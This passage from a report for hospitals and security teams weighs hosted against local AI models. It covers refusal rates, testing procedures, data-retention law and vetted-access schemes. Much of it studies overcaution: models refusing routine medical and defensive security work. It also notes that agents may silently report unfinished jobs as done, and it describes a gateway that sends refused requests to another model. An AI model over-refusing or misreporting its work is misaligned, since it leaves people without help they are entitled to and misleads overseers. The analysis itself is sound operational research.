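Much of the other testing measures the opposite error, in which a model helps an attacker. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test in September 2026 that sent 1,849 misuse prompts to six models. The two most cautious hosted models gave harmful help on under 1% of them. That is a good result for safety, but it doesn't show how often those models refuse defenders. None of these sources gives the rate at which a current model refuses ordinary defensive work.

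### Refusals in hospitals

A doctor who asks about lethal doses while treating a poisoning, or an infectious disease specialist who asks how a virus spreads, could sound like someone planning harm. This is a realistic concern for Claude Fable 5, whose filters cover biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, according to *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, a study of how the model handled health questions from the public. The study notes that researchers have rarely measured refusals of safe medical questions.

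Where researchers have measured refusals, most rates are tiny. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four hosted models in nine languages. None refused a question in English. GPT-4o had the highest overall rate, 0.44%, mainly because of refusals in Swahili and Zulu. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 answers to medical questions, even though some of the questions were potentially hazardous.

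*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) ran 610 mental health conversations through 20 models, and 18 of the models refused none of them. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, or 1.6%. The rate is low, but the model mainly refused questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care, which are the kinds a hospital would send. Fable 5 refused three, all about Alzheimer's and similar diseases.

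Fable 5 did far worse on biomedical questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight sets of test questions, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. In two sets, refusals were concentrated in basic science, including anatomy, physiology and how drugs act on receptors. In a set on rare diseases, the model refused nearly every case of inborn metabolic disease but answered many more cases of autoimmune disease in adults. The researchers found no pattern in the refusals on a set of pathology images.

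The subject matter probably explains most of the difference between 0.5% and 99.4%. A conversation about a patient's depression contains little that would trigger a biology filter, whereas a question about a metabolic pathway resembles laboratory science. Fable 5's three refusals in *HealthBench-Psych* fit this explanation, since they concerned the biology of dementia rather than the care of someone with it. If the explanation is right, the model is more likely to refuse a question about how a pesticide poisons the nerves than one about how to treat a patient who has swallowed it.

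None of these figures is specific to toxicology, overdose or infectious disease, and exam questions only roughly resemble those that come up in a busy emergency department. A poisons unit or an infectious disease ward should therefore test hosted models on its own questions. For most other hospital work, refusals are a weak reason to buy a server, because when one hosted model refuses, most others will usually answer.

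### How refusals add up over a long task

An AI agent investigating a break-in may take dozens of steps, and a refusal at any of them can stop it. Suppose the model refuses a share p of steps, the task has n steps, and each refusal is independent of the others. Then:

chance of at least one refusal = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each step of a 20-step task has an independent 5% chance of being refused, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. It would be 18% at a refusal rate of 1%, and 93% at the student study's rate of 12.2%.

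Real refusals are unlikely to be independent of each other, so the share of investigations that get stuck could be higher or lower than independence would predict. For example, a model that refuses 5% of steps would refuse 100 times in 100 investigations of 20 steps each. If those refusals cover every step of five ransomware investigations, the other 95 finish without trouble. If the model instead refuses one step in each investigation, such as decoding malicious code, all 100 get stuck.

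Campbell and colleagues found evidence of such clustering. Models refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to each refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of those closest to an answered prompt. An agent could get past a random refusal by trying again, but if the refusal follows from the material in the log, the second attempt will probably fail too. A person can reword the question or do that step by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent working alone may fail silently and report the job as finished. It is safest to test complete investigations as well as single questions, and to count how many investigations the agent finishes.

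### A test an operator can run

Cisco Talos advises security teams to begin by auditing how often hosted models refuse their requests. The following procedure takes a few days of staff time and requires no special software.

1. Collect real requests from past incidents, along with the logs and code that staff would have attached, and take out any working passwords. An operator with no incidents to draw on can use material from a training exercise. The attachments should be as messy as the real thing. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem on the Hugging Face case, recalls in an article for the training organisation SANS that the evidence was full of the AI agents' own commentary and of test code that looked like real malware.

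2. Write down what a usable answer to each request would contain before running anything. Oathout and colleagues have their graders judge the request before they see the response, because a harmless answer makes a request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious.

3. Add some requests that a model ought to refuse. Oathout and colleagues write the same topic in four versions to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, do something similar for biology research, with groups of prompts that differ only in how risky they are. Without such requests, a model that will do anything for anyone gets the best score, and an operator may not want that model on a server its whole staff can reach.

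4. Run everything on each hosted model and on any local candidate, using the account and connection that staff would use in an emergency. Warn the provider first, since a batch of malicious code may look like an attack and cost the organisation its access. Record which model actually replied, because some apps switch to a weaker one after a block.

5. Have a person sort the replies into usable, vague, refused and wrong. Outright refusals and vague answers need separate counts. Staff notice a refusal at once and can turn to the fallback, but they may spend half an hour on three paragraphs of general advice before realising that the model has avoided the question.

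6. Send each request several times, on different days. *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, which tested models on brain scans, found that GPT-4o never answered for 28% of the images, and that it refused another 18,943 times on images it did eventually answer for. A single attempt would have exaggerated the problem, but an operator in a hurry may only have time for one.

A small test can't rule out a low refusal rate. If a model refuses none of n requests, the operator can be about 95% confident that its true refusal rate is below 3/n. Sixty requests without a refusal rule out only rates above 5%, and it takes 300 to rule out rates above 1%. Twenty questions about one break-in provide less evidence than twenty about different break-ins, because the model is likely to treat questions about the same break-in alike.

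Suppose a security team tries 120 requests on its usual hosted model and on a local one, with these invented results:

| Model | Usable | Vague | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 90 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| Local | 80 | 12 | 2 | 26 |

The local model refuses far less but makes many more mistakes, so it would be a poor replacement for the hosted model. As a fallback, it only has to handle the 24 requests on which the hosted model refused or was vague. If it gives usable answers to 15 of those, the two models together cover 105 requests instead of 90. If it gives only three, its low refusal rate helps the team little. Staff also need to be able to recognise its wrong answers, since a confident mistake about which passwords an intruder took could do more damage than a refusal.

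The team should repeat the test after every model update, and every month or two even without one, because a provider can change a filter without changing the model's name. Anthropic did so with Fable 5 in July 2026, which made any June results outdated. A local model changes only when the operator changes it, so its results stay valid longer, but the team should still add requests from each new incident.

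## Deciding which data may leave the organisation

An operator has to decide which data it may send to a hosted model. Before a security team tests one on old incident logs, for example, it has to remove any working passwords. Patient records, evidence for a prosecution and drawings of a power plant require the same decision. The law lets a hospital send patient records to a hosted model under the right contract, so much of its work doesn't need a local model, although supporters of local models often argue that all confidential data does. Their argument is stronger for a few other kinds of data, which are not always the ones that seem most private.

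### What happens to a request

Encryption protects a request on its way to the provider, but the provider's computers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. The provider may discard the request once the model has answered, or keep a copy for features such as saved conversations or to look for misuse. Most of the risk comes from that copy, since staff can read it, a court can demand it and a thief can steal it.

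The table shows what providers keep for misuse monitoring. It draws on the terms of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud, on Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

| Service | Kept by default | Option for eligible customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Requests and answers, up to 30 days | Zero retention |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Requests and answers, at least 30 days | Zero retention for a limited time |
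| Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon's cloud | All traffic, up to 30 days | Zero retention until 31 December 2026 |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Samples of suspicious traffic, for human review | No storage or human review |
| Most Gemini models on Google's cloud | Suspicious requests, up to 90 days | No logging under a Master Agreement |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promise not to train their models on business customers' data without permission, so the common worry that they will is a weak reason to buy a server.

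Zero retention has gaps, however. At OpenAI it does not cover every feature, and the company keeps uploaded files and saved conversations until the customer deletes them. A hospital with a zero-retention contract could therefore upload a folder of discharge letters and still leave a copy with OpenAI. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after giving written notice.

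OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected match for manual review, even under zero retention. AWS may block such an image, store it and report it to the authorities. A child-protection team photographing injuries or a police unit examining a suspect's phone could plausibly trigger such a filter by mistake.

Courts can order a provider to keep or hand over any data it has stored. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no copies of their requests. If a hospital runs the model itself, a court can still order it to hand over its logs, but the hospital receives the order and can contest it. With a hosted model, the order may go to the provider instead.

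### What the law allows a hospital to do

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital use a cloud service for patient records if the supplier signs a business associate agreement. This contract sets out what the supplier may do with the records and how it must protect them. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, the supplier also becomes directly liable under HIPAA if it discloses records without authority, fails to safeguard them or fails to report a breach. The hospital must still assess the risks itself.

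HIPAA does not generally require hospitals to keep records on their premises. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it does not bar suppliers outside the United States either, though the hospital must consider their location in its risk assessment. A hospital that keeps psychiatric notes on its premises is therefore usually following its own policy or a stricter law.

The agreement covers particular products and settings, and staff can easily use ones it doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists Fable 5 as covered when a hospital uses the "HIPAA-ready" version of the API. The ordinary API keeps data for the same 30 days but is not covered. Connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as Gmail, work in a HIPAA-ready account, but Anthropic's agreement does not cover the data they send to other companies. A doctor could therefore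 break the hospital's rules while using a product the hospital had approved. OpenAI's agreement similarly excludes live web search.

US regulators have proposed stricter security rules, including mandatory encryption, multifactor authentication and annual penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Some vendors' pages wrongly present the rules as already in force. Regulators have postponed final action to July 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. If the rules take effect, they will apply to a hospital's own AI server as well as to its suppliers.

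In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection but allows a hospital to process it in order to provide care. The hospital can hand the processing to a supplier under a contract that limits the supplier to the hospital's instructions. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the data confidential and secure, give the hospital control over subcontractors, and require the supplier to delete or return the data when the service ends. Large-scale use of patient records also requires a written assessment of the risks to patients. Some countries add conditions. France, for example, requires companies that host health records to be certified.

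The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A hospital can send data to a country whose protections the European Commission has formally accepted, or use standard contract clauses after checking that the destination's laws do not undermine them. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covers only companies that have joined a certification scheme. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier US arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, so a hospital should check that the current one is still in force and have a plan in case it ends.

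An organisation that stores its data in Europe may still be transferring it abroad, because access by an engineer in another country can count as a transfer. OpenAI offers European customers storage and processing in the region, at a 10% surcharge for eligible newer models, but account and usage data may still leave. Microsoft's "Global" option stores data in the customer's chosen region but may process requests anywhere the model runs. Its "DataZone" option keeps processing within the EU for a hospital there, so the choice between the two can determine whether the hospital makes a transfer. Microsoft's human reviewers for European deployments work in the European Economic Area.

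### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it ended zero data retention for customers who wanted to use the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. The provider's software can recognise the attempt in a month of stored requests, but if the provider discards each request after checking it, the failures will look unrelated.

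Anthropic's staff cannot normally read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can open them when, for example, an automated system flags possible harm. Each access is logged, and reviewers cannot alter the log. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

These protections are substantial, but many customers had chosen zero retention so that no such store would exist. The change was greatest on Amazon's cloud, where customers' data had stayed within Amazon's systems with earlier Claude models. Fable 5 initially required customers there to share their requests and the model's answers with Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

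OpenAI took the opposite position in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Under this system, the customer stores its own requests, OpenAI's software searches them for patterns, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any suspected misuse.

Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement after business customers objected, Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The replacement system, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, also lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from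 autumn 2026 and is allowing eligible customers zero retention in the meantime, though it can withdraw that permission.

The 30-day rule remains the default, and the cloud companies' terms do not fully agree. AWS now stores the data itself and does not share it with Anthropic. Google Cloud still tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's page, the data stays in Google's cloud. A hospital using Fable 5 through Google Cloud should get a written answer about which is correct before it sends any records.

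The new designs reduce the conflict between preventing misuse and protecting customers' data, but they don't remove it. If an intruder uses a nurse's login to prepare an attack, Anthropic sends its warning to the hospital, where it helps only if someone reads it. With a local model, no outside company would send a warning.

The rule was also a weaker reason to run a local model than its critics suggested. A US hospital could lawfully use Fable 5 with 30-day retention, and one that insisted on zero retention could keep using older Claude models on its existing terms. A hospital could also divide its work between the two arrangements, because a customer can allow retention in one workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep zero retention in the others, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes.

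### Hospitals that run their own models

The largest documented move to local models in hospitals has taken place in China. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *DeepSeek reshaping healthcare in China's tertiary hospitals*, date its start to January 2025, when open-weight models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek began spreading from Shanghai's major hospitals to others across the country. By April, nearly 90 tertiary hospitals (the largest and most specialised class in China) had deployed one, according to *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025).

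Huashan Hospital in Shanghai tested a version of DeepSeek with 70 billion weights. Other Chinese hospitals have chosen versions ranging from 32 billion weights to the full 671 billion, which needs far more hardware. Gradient Flow's *DeepSeek in Action* reports that hospitals kept these systems on their internal networks for data security. The hospitals use them to support diagnosis, draft medical records, manage patient follow-up and assist research, so the data includes ordinary clinical records as well as administrative papers. The April article credits DeepSeek-based systems with a 40-fold gain in follow-up efficiency. That gain would come from automation, so a hosted model might have delivered it too.

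The installations in China show that many large hospitals can run a model on their own networks. They are weaker evidence that hospitals must do so to protect confidentiality. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so the hospitals there were not choosing between a local model and the contracts described above. The number of installations also doesn't show whether patients' records are any safer.

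Sheba Medical Center in Israel, by contrast, became OpenAI's first hospital partner outside the United States in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026). The agreement provides for data isolation and audits, and OpenAI will not train its models on Sheba's data. Staff will first use the system to search medical studies and guidelines, and Sheba will then add its own protocols. Neither step, however, requires sending a patient's whole record.

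Moore, in *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare*, recommends that hospitals use a mix of hosted and local models, partly because a hospital can freeze a local system and rerun the same analysis months later. A research department may want a local model for this reason, but being able to repeat an analysis doesn't keep the data confidential.

### Whose computers are safer

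A hospital that runs a local model has to protect its own server, and hospitals have a poor security record. Yale New Haven Health, a hospital group in Connecticut, reported a breach in 2025 that affected about 5.5 million people. Hosted AI providers have had smaller known leaks. In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of paying subscribers. In November 2025, an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, took the names and email addresses of some API customers, but not the requests they had sent.

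These figures cannot show which is safer, because they come from single incidents and because hospitals have held huge stores of records for decades, while AI providers have handled records for only a few years. A supplier that serves many hospitals can also lose far more records at once than a single hospital can. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processed insurance claims for much of the US health system, affected about 190 million people.

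The hospital's overall record is also the wrong figure to compare with the provider's, because patient records stay on the hospital's systems whichever model it uses. Let h be the yearly chance of a leak from those systems, p the chance of a leak from the provider's copy, and s the chance of a leak from a new local AI server. If the chances are small, the totals are roughly:

hosted risk = h + p

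local risk = h + s

The hospital's existing risk, h, is the same under both options, so the choice depends on whether p or s is larger. A bad security record still counts against the local option, because the team that failed to protect the old systems would probably run the new server too.

The amount of data at risk also depends on how long it is kept. Suppose the hospital summarises 500 letters a day. A provider with 30-day retention holds about 15,000 letters at any time, and one with zero retention holds almost none. A local server that logs every request for three years holds nearly 550,000. The hospital can avoid this build-up by deleting its logs as promptly as it would expect a provider to.

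For a small hospital with nobody watching its network at night, a zero-retention contract is probably the safer choice for ordinary records. A hospital with a capable security team could reasonably choose to run an open-weight model on its own server instead, especially if it cuts that server off from the internet.

### A sorting rule

Some data can do more damage than patient records if it leaks. A stolen password is dangerous until someone changes it, and during a break-in the team may not yet know which passwords still work. DeGrazia points out in *When Frontier Models Say No* that Hugging Face's switch to a local model kept the stolen credentials from reaching a third party, but advises against relying only on local models. A drawing of a power plant's control system may stay useful to an attacker for decades, because the owner cannot replace the plant as it would a password. The defence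 in a prosecution may ask who had copies of the evidence, so the prosecutor or police should agree before any of it goes to a supplier.

An operator can sort its data by asking these questions in order and stopping at the first "yes":

1. Does a law, court order, contract or internal policy keep this data from outside suppliers? If so, process it locally.
2. Would a leak give someone access to a system, or do lasting damage that the operator could not repair? If so, process it locally.
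3. Does it identify a patient, employee or customer, or is it otherwise confidential? If so, use a hosted model only under a contract that covers the exact product and feature.
4. If every answer is no, an ordinary business account will do.

Removing names can reduce the risk, but it seldom moves a record from the third group to the fourth. OpenAI has released an open-weight model that finds and redacts personal details, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), and a hospital can run it on site before sending data out. If such a filter caught each identifying detail with 99% probability, independently of the others, about 18% of letters containing 20 such details would still leave with at least one. Redaction is a useful extra precaution, but the hospital still needs the contract.

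The rule might work out as follows for a US hospital that has signed a business associate agreement.

| Data | Where to process it | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Published guidelines, blank forms | Hosted, ordinary account | Nothing confidential |
| Discharge letters, referral summaries | Hosted, under the agreement | HIPAA-ready product only, no connectors |
| Psychiatric notes | Local | The hospital's own policy |
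| Photographs of suspected child abuse | Local | Image filters may keep or report them |
| Logs with stolen passwords and keys | Local | Some may still work |
| The same logs with passwords and keys removed | Hosted, under the agreement | The model may still refuse |
| Network maps, drawings of backup power | Local | Useful to an attacker for years |
| Evidence held for the police | Local | Only with the investigators' consent |

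Staff shouldn't have to work through the questions for every request. The hospital can set its software to route requests by data source, so that anything from the psychiatric records system automatically goes to the local server.

The groups also determine where data can go during an outage. Discharge letters can go to the local server without a new contract, but they can go to a second hosted provider only if the hospital already has an agreement with that company. Suppose the hospital makes 1,000 requests a day, of which 50 must stay local and 700 need a contract. A server sized for the 50 would be enough on a normal day, but if the hosted model failed, it could receive 750 requests a day, 15 times its usual load.

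## Comparing the other fallbacks

If the hospital's hosted model fails, the 700 daily requests that need a contract could go to another company that has already signed one. The hospital's own server would then handle only its usual 50 requests a day instead of all 750. There are several other fallbacks like this, and an operator should buy a local model only for the failures they don't cover.

### A second provider or an older model

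An account with a second hosted provider is the simplest protection against outages. Providers mostly charge by use, so the account costs little while idle. The customer does most of the work beforehand by signing the data contract, adapting the software and asking for a rate limit high enough for an outage. A second provider also helps when a government order or a dispute concerns only one company. It is less dependable after a refusal, because OpenAI and Anthropic both filter security requests.

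An older model from the same provider needs no new contract and little testing. It was enough for most customers in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 but kept Opus 4.8 running. It doesn't help if the provider suspends the account or has a general outage, and the provider will eventually retire it. For example, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model trained for security work, from its API on 1 February 2027, so a team that keeps it in reserve will need to choose a replacement before then.

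### Renting or sharing an open-weight model

Companies such as Together AI and Baseten run open-weight models for customers on computers they manage, and Amazon and Microsoft offer similar services. Cisco Talos notes that customers can bring their own model to these services without the host adding refusals. The refusals trained into the weights remain. Talos also warns that dedicated machines are often in short supply, and that shared ones can bring back the filters and the worries about data. An operator should therefore reserve capacity before an incident. It should also check whose data centre it is renting, because one fault could stop both its usual model and its rented one if they both run on Amazon's cloud.

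Talos describes a gateway that watches for refusals and passes the refused requests to a model the operator controls. This saves time, but the gateway will probably miss vague answers, which do not look like refusals. It would also pass on requests that the hosted model was right to refuse, such as those from an intruder using a nurse's login. A security team could reasonably use such a gateway for its own members, but a hospital should not give one to its whole staff.

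Talos's most speculative proposal is a shared facility, where organisations in a sector jointly pay for a model and set its rules. They would have to agree on those rules, and they might all need the model at once. Suppose 40 hospitals share a machine that can handle four investigations at a time, and each hospital needs it on one day in 100. If their needs were independent, demand would exceed four hospitals on fewer than one day in 10,000. But if one attack hit all 40 through the same software, the machine could serve only a tenth of them at a time. A shared facility is therefore better protection against a provider's outage than against a sector-wide attack.

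### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under vetted access, a provider relaxes guardrails for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. This is the providers' main answer to refusals like those Hugging Face met. The safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), although customers can still use the models to review code or sort security alerts.

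The table shows the levels in each company's scheme. Its sources are Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's description of Daybreak, its range of security products.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
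| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | None published |

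To get Defense Access, an organisation must verify its identity, describe its security work, and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will also require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting API keys at this level. An approved team that misses the change may discover during its next incident that its access no longer works.

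The user limits on the two higher levels create a similar risk. For API customers, every administrator counts towards the limit, and if the organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until the number comes back down. A manager who adds colleagues during a break-in could make the whole team lose those relaxed safeguards.

Some blocks remain after approval. Anthropic still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage and extortion, and it warns that its filters will sometimes stop permitted work by mistake. The scheme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it does not help a poisons unit whose questions trigger the biology filter.

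OpenAI's Blue level relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. A hospital approved for Blue may therefore have to switch to an older model to get an answer, whereas Anthropic's lowest level includes Claude Mythos 5.2.

Red customers can also use models trained to refuse less, though the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a separate approval. According to OpenAI, an earlier one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of advanced security requests, so even specially approved researchers were often refused until its successor was released in August.

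According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form, passes a business identity check and waits for OpenAI's review. After approval, the relaxed safeguards stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects, and the change can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. Anthropic's Enterprise and API customers also have to turn theirs on. A team should enable and test the relaxed safeguards on the day of approval, so that nobody has to find an administrator at night.

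Some defenders will not qualify. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot override a failed verification, according to its troubleshooting guide. Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A laboratory that examines computers for the police might do better with OpenAI, which lists law enforcement and defence organisations among Daybreak's users.

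Both providers can also withdraw access. OpenAI's contract allows it to suspend a customer at its sole discretion and without a refund. In August, a user reported on OpenAI's forum that their approved access had stopped working overnight (*Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*). OpenAI has acknowledged that it removed some individuals' Blue access because of a fault in its verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. The fault affected individual accounts, not organisations, but it shows that users can lose approval without doing anything wrong.

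### Applying during a break-in

Neither company's published instructions include an emergency route for an organisation under attack. Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours, so even a two-day wait would have been too long. Applicants to Anthropic cannot edit a submitted application and have to wait seven days after a rejection before reapplying. If each decision took two days, a team that applied from the wrong account would wait about 11 days. Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days for the Mythos models.

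The nearest substitute is a security firm that already has access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM and NCC Group among the firms that can use the company's restricted models in customers' investigations and other security work, without giving customers direct access. Anthropic approves similar services, in which the firm's staff use Claude and the customer receives only the finished work. A small hospital could contract with such a firm in advance and call it when something goes wrong. It should ask whether the firm's approval covers work for clients, since Anthropic requires a separate application for that. The hospital's logs would also pass through two outside companies instead of one.

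SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reported a July complaint from Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, that no leading provider gave legitimate incident responders a verified way round the guardrails. Her complaint was too strong, since both companies had run vetted access schemes since at least April. But responders who had not already joined had to apply, which is little use during a break-in.

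Both companies have since changed their schemes. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its scheme in July and urged other defenders to apply. Hugging Face had already begun its investigation with open-weight models when its team and OpenAI's made contact. In August, OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red levels. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level with three and listed incident response and malware analysis under the lowest. At the time, it aimed to answer within seven business days, and it has since cut the target for Defense Access to two days.

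Based on these dates, the companies may have been responding to the Hugging Face case, but both had been widening access before then. The shorter wait helps a team that applies before a break-in more than one that applies during it.

### Who received the restricted models first

In early April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found the model powerful at spotting vulnerabilities and potentially at exploiting them. Anthropic named Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software, among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations received the model.

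None of the named launch partners was a hospital or a utility. Starting with large software companies made sense, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, every hospital that installs the update gets the fix. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations. But hospitals also have to fix their own badly configured systems and investigate their own break-ins, and other companies' access does not help with that. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough, and started a programme that sends models and engineers to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

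OpenAI also started with a selected group. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced the scheme's first participants in April, including vulnerability researchers and large companies. In September its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, and aimed to have all of it used within six months. The plan includes a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among US public bodies, including public hospitals. The pilot's first group is public-sector and water-system defenders. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that expressing interest guarantees neither access nor a timetable. A small hospital should apply, but continue its other preparations.

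Anthropic's scheme didn't offer ordinary security teams a Mythos model until about six months after Glasswing began. Epoch AI estimates that the best closed models are six to seven months ahead of open-weight models in cybersecurity. If that was true of Mythos Preview, a team left out in April would have waited about as long for vetted access as for a comparable model it could download.

### Can vetted access replace a tested model?

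Rob T. Lee writes for SANS that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He co-authored the Hugging Face post-mortem that gives the same advice, and he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for that reason. His argument is strongest against a team that plans to apply for an exception only when it gets its first refusal. A team that gained approval months ago and has run its old cases through the provider's less restricted model does have a tested model, but it still depends on the provider's service, filters and continued approval.

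The providers argue that checking identity lets them give defenders stronger models without giving attackers the same help. OpenAI concedes in its application form that the checks will not prevent all misuse, but they let the company monitor users and cut them off, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. Talos doubts that defenders still gain much from verified access, because open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that hosted models still have a useful advantage, at least in cybersecurity.

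How much that advantage matters depends on the job. OpenAI describes using GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, which an attacker could have combined. For that kind of search, a two-week wait for approval hardly matters, and a stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one misses. During a break-in, a somewhat weaker model that is ready and answers may be more useful. The providers therefore have the better case for planned security work and Lee for emergencies, so a team that does both has good reason to want both models.

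### Working without AI

Staff can also do the work themselves. This protects confidentiality and works even if a model, provider or network fails, as long as someone has kept printed copies of the procedures. But it takes longer. Suppose a hospital writes 500 discharge letters a day, and each takes three minutes with a model or ten by hand. Without the model, staff would need an extra 58 hours a day, or about seven people's shifts. Over a 19-day suspension, that would come to more than 1,100 hours.

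Some tasks cannot wait or expand in this way. If Hugging Face's team had read its log by hand, the intruder might have used the stolen passwords before the team finished. Staff who have not written a letter or read a log unaided for two years will also be slower than they remember. Having them work without the model for an occasional day would show how much they have slowed.

### Which fallback covers which failure

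The table assumes the operator has prepared each fallback in advance. The column for government orders covers orders that switch off the usual hosted model.

| Fallback | Outage | Government order | Refusal | Data that must stay in-house | Loss of internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted provider | Mostly | Mostly | Sometimes | No | No |
| Older model, same provider | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
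| Rented open-weight model | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Vetted access | No | No | Mostly, for security work | No | No |
| Shared facility | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Working without AI | Slowly | Slowly | Slowly | Slowly | Slowly |
| Local model | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Only a local model and working by hand cover the last two columns. An operator that has no such data and can manage without the internet has much less reason to use a local model, because it can combine cheaper fallbacks to cover the other columns.

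*A small hospital with a second hosted provider.* The earlier estimate for a hospital was 226 lost hours a year, 65 of them from outages and rate limits. A second provider with the same rate of outages and rate limits would be unavailable about 0.7% of the time. If the two failed independently, the hospital would be without both for about two hours a year. If one lost hour in ten affected both, it would be without both for 23 hours, still a large improvement for the price of a second contract.

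Refusals are rare in most of the hospital's work, and the second model will often answer when the first does not. For a break-in, the hospital can rely on a security firm with vetted access. The second provider cannot take the psychiatric notes that hospital policy keeps on the premises, but staff could summarise them by hand if there are only a few a day. The provider is also unreachable if the internet connection fails, though a backup mobile connection would deal with many such failures. This hospital could reasonably decide against a local model.

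A large security team with vetted access investigates break-ins every week, so refusals disrupt its work far more than the hospital's. Defense Access should remove most refusals, but not all. It doesn't help during an outage and helps little against a government order. In June 2026, some US organisations got Mythos 5 back five days before the public got Fable 5, but they had still been without Mythos 5 for two weeks. A second provider would cover most such losses if it had also approved the team.

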